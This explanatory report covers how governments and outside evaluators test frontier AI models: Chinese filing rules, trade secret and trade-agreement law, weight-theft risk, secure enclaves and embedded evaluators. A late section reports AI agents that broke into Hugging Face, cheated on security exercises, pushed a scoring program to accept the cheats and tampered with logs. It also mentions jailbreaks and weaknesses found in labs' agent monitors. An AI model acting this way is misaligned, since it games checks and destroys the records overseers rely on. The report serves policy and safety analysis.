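In its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), TC260 told providers to pay attention to the risk that AI might deceive humans or copy itself, or that someone might use it to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The 2025 standard omits this clause, which may make little difference because the 2024 document set no test for any of these dangers.

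Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that regulating political content had always been the Communist Party's top priority, although some officials care deeply about other harms, especially to children. *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* (Woo, 2025) reports that Chinese chatbots are safer than American ones by some measures, with less violence and pornography. But recent tests in English found that they could be easier to jailbreak, and Sheehan said that a motivated user could still get dangerous information out of them.

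China has a separate body for catastrophic risks, the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. It describes itself as the country's counterpart to the British and American institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The association has no role in the filing process that the Guangzhou guide describes.

### How far officials check a company's own assessment

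Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the 2025 standard, doubts that officials can enforce the standard's stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) calls enforcement "relatively lax", noting that companies had registered only 546 AI models by March 2024, 70 of them large language models. The low count is weak evidence of lax enforcement, since a slow and demanding review would also produce a short list.

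MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives official figures of 446 services filed nationally in 2025, bringing the total to 748 by year-end. The national office therefore approved an average of between eight and nine services a week, while also handling those that failed. At that rate, it could put many questions to each model but could hardly inspect each training dataset closely.

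Officials can also check a company's claims about its model more easily than its claims about its data. If a company reports that 95 per cent of the model's answers were acceptable, an official can log in to the test account and ask a few hundred new questions. Checking a report that 97 per cent of the training data was acceptable requires access to the dataset, so that the official can draw a new sample. The standard doesn't specify who should draw the sample, and it doesn't bar a company from sampling repeatedly until it gets a good result.

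Woo describes a finding that raises doubts about the tests of answers too. When American researchers downloaded Chinese models and ran them on their own computers, much of the censorship disappeared. They concluded that companies add much of it after training. Yet the standard's 90 per cent pass rate applies to a model's answers before any filter. The researchers may have asked harder questions than the companies did, the published models may have differed from the versions that officials reviewed, or some companies may have relied on their filters to pass.

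### Newer rules

China had no comprehensive AI law when *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) appeared in October. The government has added narrower rules. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. An October 2025 update to the Cybersecurity Law added language on monitoring and assessing AI risks, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

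In December 2025, CAC published draft measures on services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. The final rules took effect in July 2026, according to the South China Morning Post.

The newest policy concerns AI agents, which can act for a user as well as answer questions. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where companies may use agents, and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For office work and entertainment, the policy relies mainly on companies to assess themselves, according to *Boiling the Frog* (2026). The government is also preparing a safety standard for agents that would be mandatory, unlike the 2025 standard for generative AI.

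## Trade secret law and source code clauses in trade agreements

The AI laws give developers few grounds for refusing a government tester, so a developer that wants to withhold its secrets must rely on older law. In the United States, the leading precedent is a dispute over pesticides. In some other countries, trade agreements limit what governments can demand from foreign software companies.

### Monsanto's pesticide data

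To sell a pesticide in the United States, a company must register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit data on its effects on health and the environment. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing this data. A 1978 law let EPA use one company's data to judge a later applicant's product, and publish much of that data. Monsanto sued under the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without just compensation. A trial court agreed with Monsanto and ordered EPA to stop both practices.

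In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court set aside that order but accepted part of Monsanto's argument. Missouri law recognised trade secrets as property, and the Court held that the Takings Clause protects such property. A trade secret is valuable because competitors do not have it, so an agency can destroy the owner's property by publishing the secret or letting a rival benefit from it.

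Whether EPA had taken anything depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted each set of data.

| Date of submission | Terms in force | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No specific promise about health and safety data | No taking |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | EPA could not publish designated trade secrets or use them for a rival's application | A taking if EPA broke the promise and Monsanto wasn't adequately compensated |
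| From 1 October 1978 | EPA could publish much of the data, and use it for rivals after ten years | No taking |

After 1978, Monsanto knew the terms and still submitted data to be able to sell pesticides. The Court said that such a voluntary exchange "can hardly be called a taking", as long as the conditions are rationally related to a legitimate government interest. It noted that if Monsanto valued the secrecy of a product's data more than the American market, it could sell that product only abroad.

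Justice O'Connor disagreed with the majority about the earliest data. A general criminal law already barred federal employees from disclosing trade secrets, and she saw no reason Monsanto should need a second promise in the pesticide law to expect secrecy. Her argument is persuasive, but the majority's view is the law, so a company that hands over secrets without a specific promise of secrecy takes a considerable risk.

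Even a company with a good claim usually can't stop the government from using its secrets and has to sue for compensation afterwards. It also can't recover every loss that disclosure causes. If EPA published data showing that a pesticide had harmful side effects and sales fell, the loss would not be a taking, because it would come from customers learning about the product rather than rivals learning how to copy it. By the same reasoning, CAISI could report that a model helps novices make biological weapons without owing the developer compensation for lost customers.

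### Applying the case to model weights

The weights of a closed model would very probably count as a trade secret, because they are valuable and the developer guards them closely. Published weights would not, since an owner who makes a secret public loses the property right in it.

Monsanto's dispute with EPA was about what the agency did with the data after receiving it. That suggests that requiring a developer to give a government tester its weights would not by itself be a taking. If DOE collected weights under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, tested the model and deleted its copy, no rival would have gained anything. The developer would have a much stronger claim if the department passed the weights to a competitor.

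But that claim would still depend on what the developer had reason to expect. The bill contains no promise of confidentiality, so a developer would be in roughly the position Monsanto was in before 1972, and Monsanto lost its claim for that period. Executive Order 14409 at least calls for "appropriate" nondisclosure requirements. A signed agreement specifying who could use the weights, and for what, would come closer to the 1972 guarantee. A developer dealing with CAISI or the National Security Agency should therefore get those limits in writing before transferring anything.

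The analogy with pesticides is uncertain. The Court relied partly on the long history of federal pesticide regulation, and AI has no comparable history. A developer that trained a model before any testing law existed could argue that it had no warning. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) supports that argument by describing the relevant expectations as those the owner had when it developed the information. In Monsanto's case, however, the Court looked at the law on the date the company submitted its data, which would favour the government. Congress could avoid most of this problem by applying a testing law only to models trained after the law passed.

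Weights also differ from the data that Monsanto submitted because a copy of the weights is the product, or most of it, rather than evidence about it. The 1978 law gave manufacturing processes more protection than safety results, and allowed EPA to publish details of those processes only if necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk. A court might well see a careless transfer of weights as more serious than the publication of a toxicity study.

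The most important uncertainty is whether permission to sell a model counts as a benefit that the government can offer in exchange for secrets. In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), the Supreme Court held that the right to sell raisins is not such a benefit, and said Monsanto's case was different because pesticides are dangerous. A model that can help someone attack a power grid is more like a pesticide than like raisins, but a testing law based on computing power alone would also cover models that turn out to be harmless.

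### xAI's lawsuit over training data

In a pending case filed in December 2025, xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, is suing California over AB 2013, which requires public summaries of training data. According to Mondaq's *XAI Challenges California's Training Data Transparency Act*, xAI argued in its complaint that disclosing the size, types and purpose of its datasets would destroy its ability to keep that information from others.

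A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general. The company had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. xAI appealed, and the appeals court heard arguments on 18 November but had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

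A developer could identify a trade secret more easily in its weights than in its training data, because the weights are one set of files that no rival has, whereas many companies train on overlapping collections of web pages. But xAI is objecting to publication, which permanently destroys a secret. Confidential disclosure to a tester does not, so even if xAI wins its takings claim, the ruling might not help a developer that wants to withhold data from CAISI.

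xAI also argues that the law compels it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* considers this the greater threat to other disclosure laws, because a broad ruling could reach the safety reports that California, New York and Illinois require. The judge found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this ground, but treated AB 2013 as a duty to inform the public, as opposed to a duty to report to the government. A ruling limited to public disclosure would leave most government testing alone.

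### What protects secrets inside a federal agency

The criminal law that Justice O'Connor had in mind is the Trade Secrets Act, which bars federal officers and employees from disclosing a company's trade secrets "in any manner or to any extent not authorized by law", according to the Department of Commerce's *Trade Secrets Act*. An offender faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and loses their job. A CAISI employee who gave a developer's fine-tuning data to a friend at a rival company would be committing a crime. The Act also applies to official decisions, so the head of an agency can't order the data's release without legal authority.

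The Act covers federal staff and a few other groups, including private-sector employees assigned to an agency under a particular exchange programme. It doesn't cover ordinary testing contractors, so the agency would have to bind them to secrecy through a contract or another law. That would matter for the outside assessors in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

The Act doesn't stop an agency from using a secret internally either. The US Supreme Court held that EPA would not violate the Act by consulting one company's data when judging another company's application. The Act would probably also allow CAISI to use one developer's safeguard code to work out how to attack another developer's safeguards. It is less certain whether CAISI could pass the code to a different agency, but it could if any statute authorised the transfer. The pesticide law, for example, let EPA reveal product formulas to other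 federal agencies it consulted.

Outside requests for the material fall under the Freedom of Information Act, whose exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information given to the government. Until 2019, lower courts required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. According to the Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court dropped that requirement in a case about a newspaper's request for data on food-stamp spending at individual stores. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

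A closed model's weights, code and training data would easily meet this test if the developer handed them over under a confidentiality agreement. The Court left open whether information can be confidential without a government promise to keep it private. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill includes no such promise, so DOE might have to argue that point in court before it could refuse a request for internal safety documents. Weights and code, however, would probably qualify separately as trade secrets.

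The exemption fits the results of the government's own tests less well, because an agency doesn't obtain a score from the developer when the agency's own staff produced it. The agency could still redact details that would reveal the developer's secrets. The exemption also allows an agency to withhold information but doesn't require it to, though the Trade Secrets Act often will.

Justice Breyer, in partial dissent, wanted to keep a requirement that disclosure cause genuine harm to the owner's business. He worried that companies and agencies could otherwise hide their dealings with each other whenever both preferred secrecy. His concern has some force for AI testing, because exemption 4 might cover an embarrassing account of a failed safeguard if the company kept it private and officials had promised secrecy.

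Neither law prevents the theft of model weights from a government computer. An outside hacker who copied them would be breaking other criminal laws, but not the Trade Secrets Act, because prosecutors must show that the defendant was a federal officer or employee, according to the Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*. The developer might also struggle to win compensation for a taking, since the government would not have chosen to disclose the secret.

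### The ban on source code demands

Trade secret law mostly controls what officials do with material they have received, while the source code clauses in trade agreements limit governments' power to demand it. The Trans-Pacific Partnership, signed in 2016, contained an early version of such a clause. *The Trouble With the TPP, Day 27* (Geist, 2016) called it one of the more surprising provisions in the agreement's e-commerce chapter. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement, but the remaining countries kept the clause in its successor, the CPTPP. The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which took effect in 2020, has a similar clause that also covers algorithms.

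Article 19.16 of USMCA bars governments from requiring access to source code as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software. Canada therefore couldn't adopt a general rule requiring American developers to submit their safeguard code before offering a chatbot to Canadians, unless an exception applied.

The USMCA clause protects only software owned by a person or company from another member country. It doesn't restrict the American government's demands on OpenAI or Anthropic, so they couldn't use it as a defence against the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. It could help a Canadian developer that wanted to sell in the United States. USMCA also doesn't protect American companies from Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, because the EU isn't a member.

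The main agreements differ in what they protect and in the exceptions they allow.

| Agreement | What a government may not demand | Exceptions most relevant to AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| USMCA, Article 19.16 | Source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of market access | A regulator's specific investigation, inspection or examination, with safeguards against disclosure |
| CPTPP, Article 14.17 | Source code of mass-market software, as a condition of market access | Software used for critical infrastructure; changes to code needed to comply with the law |
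| EU-UK agreement, Article 207 | Source code, whether or not market access depends on it | Courts and competition authorities; regulators protecting the public safety of users online |

Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, complains that USMCA's digital trade chapter allows governments far fewer exceptions than the Trans-Pacific Partnership did. This is only partly true for source code. Unlike the CPTPP's source code clause, USMCA's is not limited to mass-market software, but its exception for regulators is more useful to an AI tester than anything in the CPTPP clause as reproduced in Open Rights Group's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership*. The CPTPP limit could still matter for a model such as Mythos 5, which may not be mass-market software because Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations.

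### Routine testing and the exception for regulators

It is unclear whether the USMCA exception covers a programme that tests every frontier model before release. A government could argue that each test is a specific examination of one named model. The exception mentions inspections and examinations as well as enforcement, which suggests that officials don't need to suspect a violation first.

But this reading would leave little of the ban, because any government that wanted source code from every foreign company could call its demand an examination and make sales depend on it. The clause exists to prevent that. The word "specific" makes more sense if officials need a reason to look at a particular product. If Canadian testers found that a filter let through requests about pathogens, they could reasonably demand the filter's code to find out why, but a standing demand for the code of every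 model would be much harder to defend.

The clause also doesn't apply to access that a developer grants voluntarily, and USMCA has a general exception for measures that a government considers necessary to protect its essential security. A review of whether models can help with biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure would have a good chance of qualifying for that exception, unlike a review of whether they discriminate in hiring.

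Some agreements contain a broader exclusion. The source code article in the *UK-Australia Free Trade Agreement* doesn't apply to information that a government holds or processes, or to measures on collecting that information. Read literally, this exclusion would exempt any demand for source code that a government planned to keep and examine. The drafters probably had ordinary government records in mind, because the literal reading would cancel much of the article's ban on such demands. USMCA and the CPTPP have similar exclusions in their digital trade chapters, so how to read them could become an issue in a dispute over AI testing.

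### Whether weights are source code or algorithms

Weights don't fit the usual meaning of source code, because no programmer writes them or could read them as instructions. A developer might have a better argument that they are an algorithm, but that argument also has weaknesses. USMCA defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result", according to Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*. Weights are numbers that a program uses while carrying out its steps, and the steps are in the program's code. Article 19.16 also protects an algorithm only if it is "expressed in that source code", and weights are normally stored in separate files.

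The clause's existing words favour the narrower reading, which protects the program but not the weights. The developer could reply that the weights serve the same function as hand-written rules in ordinary software, so a clause that left them out would defeat its purpose. A program that runs a language model can be quite short, and almost everything that distinguishes a good model from a bad one is in the weights. This is a good argument for changing the clause.

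Under the narrower reading, a government could demand a model's weights but not the training script, even though developers have far more to lose from handing over the weights. The clause would also not cover training data, fine-tuning data or user records. The system prompt is harder to classify. It resembles source code more than the weights do, because people write it as instructions for a machine to follow, but negotiators probably did not intend the term to include ordinary English.

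### The American reversal and the USMCA review

The United States was once the main advocate of these clauses. *The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement Fact Sheet*, from the Office of the US Trade Representative, lists protection against forced disclosure of source code and algorithms among the agreement's achievements. American negotiators sought similar language in talks on electronic commerce at the World Trade Organization (WTO). In October 2023, the Biden administration withdrew its support for that language and for its proposals on cross-border data flows, saying it wanted to leave Congress room to regulate technology companies. The text WTO negotiators released in July 2024 had no source code clause.

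That decision didn't change USMCA or any other existing agreement. It had little legal effect on American testing because the clauses don't protect American companies from their own government. But it ended American pressure on dozens of other countries to accept a ban that could have complicated their own AI testing.

USMCA required its members to review the agreement in 2026. *Comments to USTR Regarding the Trade Agreement* (2025), a submission to the US government by the technology policy think tank ITIF, urged renewal. The review ended without an extension and led to annual reviews, according to *USMCA Chapter 19*, a guide by the compliance vendor The Art of Service. The agreement is still due to run until 2036, so the source code clause remains in force until then unless the members amend it or withdraw.

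ICPA, an association of trade compliance professionals, found no comprehensive American or Mexican proposal on digital trade in published government documents. Its *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* lists a side letter or an agreed interpretation on source code and model weights as a possible change. Such a letter could settle whether weights are covered. If it extended the ban to them, Canada and Mexico would want it to state clearly that testing before release counts as an examination.

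## Ways to test a model without taking possession of it

Trade secret law can't bring back a stolen copy of a model's weights, so developers have a security objection to handing over the weights even where the law clearly lets a government ask for them. Testers can avoid much of the risk of theft by using a copy that the developer still controls, but they then depend more on the developer.

### The risk of a second copy

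A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte per parameter, takes up 1 terabyte. A thief with a connection of 1 gigabit a second could copy it in about 2.2 hours. If outgoing traffic were capped at 10 gigabytes a day, the theft would take 100 days, which gives the owner a good chance of noticing. A thief who first compressed the weights to half a byte per parameter would still need 50 days. A developer can set such a cap on its own servers but not on a government's, and a cap doesn't prevent an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

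The 10-gigabyte daily cap would hardly affect a tester who only reads answers, since it allows 2.5 million answers a day at 4 kilobytes each. Activations take up far more space. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte numbers for every token. Recording all of them for 500 questions of 100 tokens each would produce 100 gigabytes, or ten days' allowance. It would be more practical to analyse the activations on the developer's machines and export only the results.

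The best-known analysis of weight theft is a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the think tank RAND. It sets out five levels of security and considers attackers from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of the report from a co-author's security company, counts 38 distinct ways to attack. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, level 1 keeps out amateurs and level 3 deals with cybercrime syndicates or disloyal insiders. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* defines level 5 as security that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. A government office that held several companies' unreleased models would probably need level 5, because foreign intelligence services would badly want those models.

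In 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools taken from the National Security Agency (NSA). Attackers used one of the tools in WannaCry, the ransomware that disrupted British hospitals in 2017. The NSA now decides which models the White House framework covers. The leak shows that an agency with great expertise in computer security can still lose its most sensitive material, although a terabyte of model weights is much harder to move unnoticed than hacking tools, which are small files.

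Developers' security is imperfect too. According to the FAR.AI talk, they sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops, so a classified government network might well be safer. But a second copy adds to the total risk of theft even if it is safer than the first. If the chance of the weights being stolen in a given year were 5 per cent for the developer and 2 per cent for the government, and the two risks were independent, the chance of a theft from at least one of them would be 6.9 per cent.

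### Testing on the developer's servers

The simplest alternative leaves the weights where they are and has the developer's machines run the tester's prompts, training examples and analysis programs.

The tester has to trust the developer to run each job as requested, but can check some of this. For instance, the tester could include a made-up fact in the training examples and then ask the model about that fact. A correct answer would show that the training took place, but not that the developer trained the model it plans to release.

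The developer can also read the tester's questions unless it turns off its logs, and it could train its next model on them. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), who work for Google DeepMind, write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that strict contracts and rules against logging have long kept outside testers' prompts confidential. But an outsider usually can't verify that a company has followed such rules.

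Hosted access is quick to arrange, and developers already use it. OpenAI gave outside groups secure access to early versions of GPT-5 for tests that included planning laboratory work and offensive hacking. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the nonprofit METR access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR also received the models' raw reasoning text, which OpenAI had not said it gave to UK AISI.

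Charnock and colleagues found that hosted access to activations is much rarer. Developers already offer fine-tuning interfaces to paying customers, so the obstacle isn't mainly technical. The developer must supply computing power and staff and check that no request would reveal the weights, but those costs are small next to the cost of training a frontier model.

### Classified facilities

Officials testing whether a model can correct a flawed weapon design can't send the real design to a company's ordinary servers. The developer can instead install the model on offline machines in a secure government building, where company staff without security clearance can't watch the tests.

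Whether the government takes possession of a model depends on who controls the machines that hold its weights. NIST's announcement of CAISI's classified testing leaves that unclear, as do the reports of storage under the White House framework. If an agency owns the machines, the developer has to trust it to limit copying and delete the weights afterwards.

Classified testing is slow and expensive to set up. Holding a terabyte of weights in memory takes 13 processors with 80 gigabytes each, which have to be installed on site, and each new version of the model has to be delivered on a disk. Faults would also take longer to fix, because the engineers who understand the model may not have clearance. The version of o1 that struggled to use tools in 2024 would have been even harder to repair in a classified facility. It makes sense to use such facilities only for tests that require them and to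 run the rest through a hosted interface.

### Secure enclaves

The developer may learn the test questions if it hosts the model, but if it hands over the weights, the tester may fail to keep them secure. *Position* (2025), a paper on outside evaluation, calls this the mutual privacy problem. A secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer that even the machine's owner can't read, is an attempt to solve it with hardware. The developer sends in the encrypted model, the tester sends in the encrypted questions, and only the results that both sides agreed on come out.

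Before sending anything, each side can ask for an attestation, which is a record of the software in the enclave, signed with a key built into the hardware. The record covers every layer from the start-up code to the test program. If anyone has changed the test program since both sides approved it, the record won't match the approved version, and either side can refuse to send its files.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried using a secure enclave for this in 2024 with UK AISI and Anthropic. The trial used stand-ins for the secret material, according to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for an Anthropic model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for UK AISI's questions. A researcher wrote the test program using dummy versions of the model and the data. Staff at UK AISI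 and Anthropic then reviewed and signed the program, and the enclave ran it, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files and running the test took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, so people spent almost 27 minutes preparing and approving one program. At that rate, a tester who revised the program 40 times would need about 18 hours for preparation and approval. Reviews of a real unreleased model would probably take longer, since a mistake could expose the weights.

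OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 pilot didn't protect anyone's actual secrets. In August 2026, Google DeepMind took part in a test that did, using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The research institute AVERI tested the model with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own prompts. Google kept the weights hidden from the testers and couldn't see the prompts or the answers.

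This is good evidence that the method works for a fixed set of questions, but weaker evidence about the models that most concern governments, because Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller models and was already public. A larger model has to run on many processors, and Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between them could reveal information about the model. Nobody has yet shown how to prevent that at the scale of a frontier test.

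An enclave also moves trust to other companies, since both sides have to trust the chip's maker and whoever checks the attestations. NVIDIA and Microsoft checked them in the 2024 pilot. The Gemini pilot ran on Google's own cloud, so testers had more reason to want someone other than Google to check.

In principle, a tester could submit any program, including one that retrains the model or reads its activations, though the program in the 2024 pilot only generated answers. The developer would have to approve the program, so it would learn the tester's method even if it never saw the questions. The researcher in the pilot could see the model's full architecture. A developer would want to hide the architecture of a secret model, but a tester who doesn't know how a model's layers fit together would find it hard to write a program that examines them.

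If a test is hidden from the developer, its engineers also can't notice when the tester has chosen a bad setting. OpenAI noticed one when it saw that the ARC-AGI-3 harness was deleting its model's reasoning. For now, enclaves seem best suited to secret questionnaires that a tester runs many times without changes, and poorly suited to open-ended attempts to break a safeguard.

The method slows a processor by less than 5 per cent, according to Trask and colleagues. Most of the money has gone on development. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* records a recommended grant of $10,943,400 over two years from Open Philanthropy. NIST has agreed to work with OpenMined's software on ways to evaluate AI while protecting developers' secrets.

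### Checking that the public gets the same model

The public learns little from even a secure and thorough test if the developer then releases a different model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. A result from an early checkpoint may no longer hold after further training, and even a launch candidate can change before launch.

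A hash can help check whether the released model is the one that was tested. It is a short string computed from a file, and it changes completely if anyone alters a single number in the file. The developer gives the tester a hash of the tested weights and computes another at release. If an independent person watches both calculations and the strings match, the files are identical. But this doesn't show which file the company's servers are running. An enclave could include the hash in its signed record, though the company would then have to run its public service in enclaves too.

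A hash can also be too strict a check, because developers may compress a model before release to make it cheaper to run, which changes the hash even if the answers barely change. A hash of the weights also doesn't cover the system prompt, the filters or the harness, so a tester would need separate hashes for those, or at least copies of the settings.

The tester can also compare the released model's answers with those of the model it tested. It saves the model's answers during the test, opens an ordinary customer account after the release and sends the same prompts again. If the two versions gave clearly different answers to 1 per cent of prompts, a random set of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those prompts. A model's answers to the same prompt can vary at random, so the tester has to send each prompt several times and compare how often each kind of answer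 appears. The account shouldn't be in the tester's name, because a developer that recognised it could secretly give that account the tested version.

Taking possession of the tested weights wouldn't solve this problem, because the government still couldn't see what the company's servers are running and would have to do the same comparisons. It could compare the weights directly only if the developer published them.

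### Working inside the company

Testers can use the developer's computers, on its premises, to study how a model came to behave as it does without taking a copy of the weights. Apollo Research proposes that they examine versions of the model saved during training, the reward signals, the fine-tuning data and the company's response to warning signs. It argues that testing only the finished model won't be enough to detect scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims.

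Restrictions on copying files won't stop people from remembering secrets they learn during testing. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass on a valuable idea about how to build a model. Developers therefore have some reason to care which other companies an evaluator works for, even if it never has access to the weights.

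METR did a short investigation of this kind after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They found that within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on a whole set of security exercises. The agents then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Outside investigators depend heavily on logs, so a developer may have to prove that its records are intact before anyone can rely on them.

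OpenAI set some of the limits on the investigation described in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). The report covers 26 June to 13 July, but OpenAI defined the incident itself as lasting from 7 to 13 July. The company could also redact the report. The investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. That statement is valuable because readers can't see what was removed. However, three people could not have done a full audit of the company in six days.

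### The September pledges and the White House accord

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company and give them access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

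The White House accord of 29 September is less specific. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed it. Each company promised to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, give an internal team the power to make those controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the work. The auditor checks whether the company has adopted the controls, and doesn't necessarily test a model. For example, an auditor might discover that a company skipped its own biology tests without being able to run those tests itself.

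The company chooses its auditor, who needs no government licence, unlike the verifiers in the FRONTIER Act. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees this as a sensible way to keep the rules flexible. It suggests that the Federal Trade Commission might punish a company that breaks its public promise, but points out that the accord doesn't establish who decides whether controls are "robust" or what happens to a company that fails. Without a standard, it would be hard to prove that a company had broken its promise. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) adds that the accord left open how much access the outsiders would get and who would pay them.

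### What the companies have done since

Negotiations went badly at first. Reuters' sources said that on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve whole reports. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have company employees watch the embedded teams work, and another was to bar evaluators from working at two competing laboratories at the same time.

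By 15 October, Anthropic had given six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment staff, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings. METR can publicly object to redactions without revealing the redacted information.

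OpenAI's agreements with its four outside evaluators followed on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out their terms.

| Evaluator and company | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Only one training run in the first phase |
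| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against the company | Can't publish what staff say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals and training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

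Anthropic's terms are closer to the September promise. Its refusal to share customer data limits METR little if METR is studying what the models do inside the company. Its refusal to share architecture could matter more, for the same reason it would in an enclave. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it generally tries to share architecture after an internal review when there is a strong reason. METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's material.

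Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that their access is nothing like an employee's. They can't read the company's Slack messages, OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to, and none of them is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. He is right that this falls short of Altman's pledge. But the agreements allow some deeper technical work, including Goodfire's study of model internals.

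Anthropic has also created lower tiers of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It needs the company's approval to publish its review. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive more information and won't need approval to publish, although Anthropic can still redact their reports.

### Staff, money and independence

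Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he notes that large banks, which Anthropic uses as a comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners. Bank examiners also have legal powers, while METR has access because Anthropic invited it.

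His objection is strong if the aim is to certify that a company is safe, but much weaker if the aim is to find problems. METR reports that in three weeks, one of its employees found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents. In another three-week exercise, a METR employee and a Redwood employee found several new ones in OpenAI's monitoring system.

METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so it can afford larger teams than before. Other evaluators may depend on the companies they examine. Anthropic's first choice as an embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for that work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in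 an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratory they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

Thieves also target outside evaluators. In two incidents in 2026, attackers stole a METR key for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who use code names for them (METR, 2026). The AI Security Institute announced in October that it had changed the security of its frontier evaluations and still had work to do.

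Employees' willingness to talk may matter as much as access to files. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them told CNBC they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, colleagues who believe the researchers' account will be careful about what they tell an assessor. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff. OpenAI limits whom assessors can talk to, which makes such interviews less useful.
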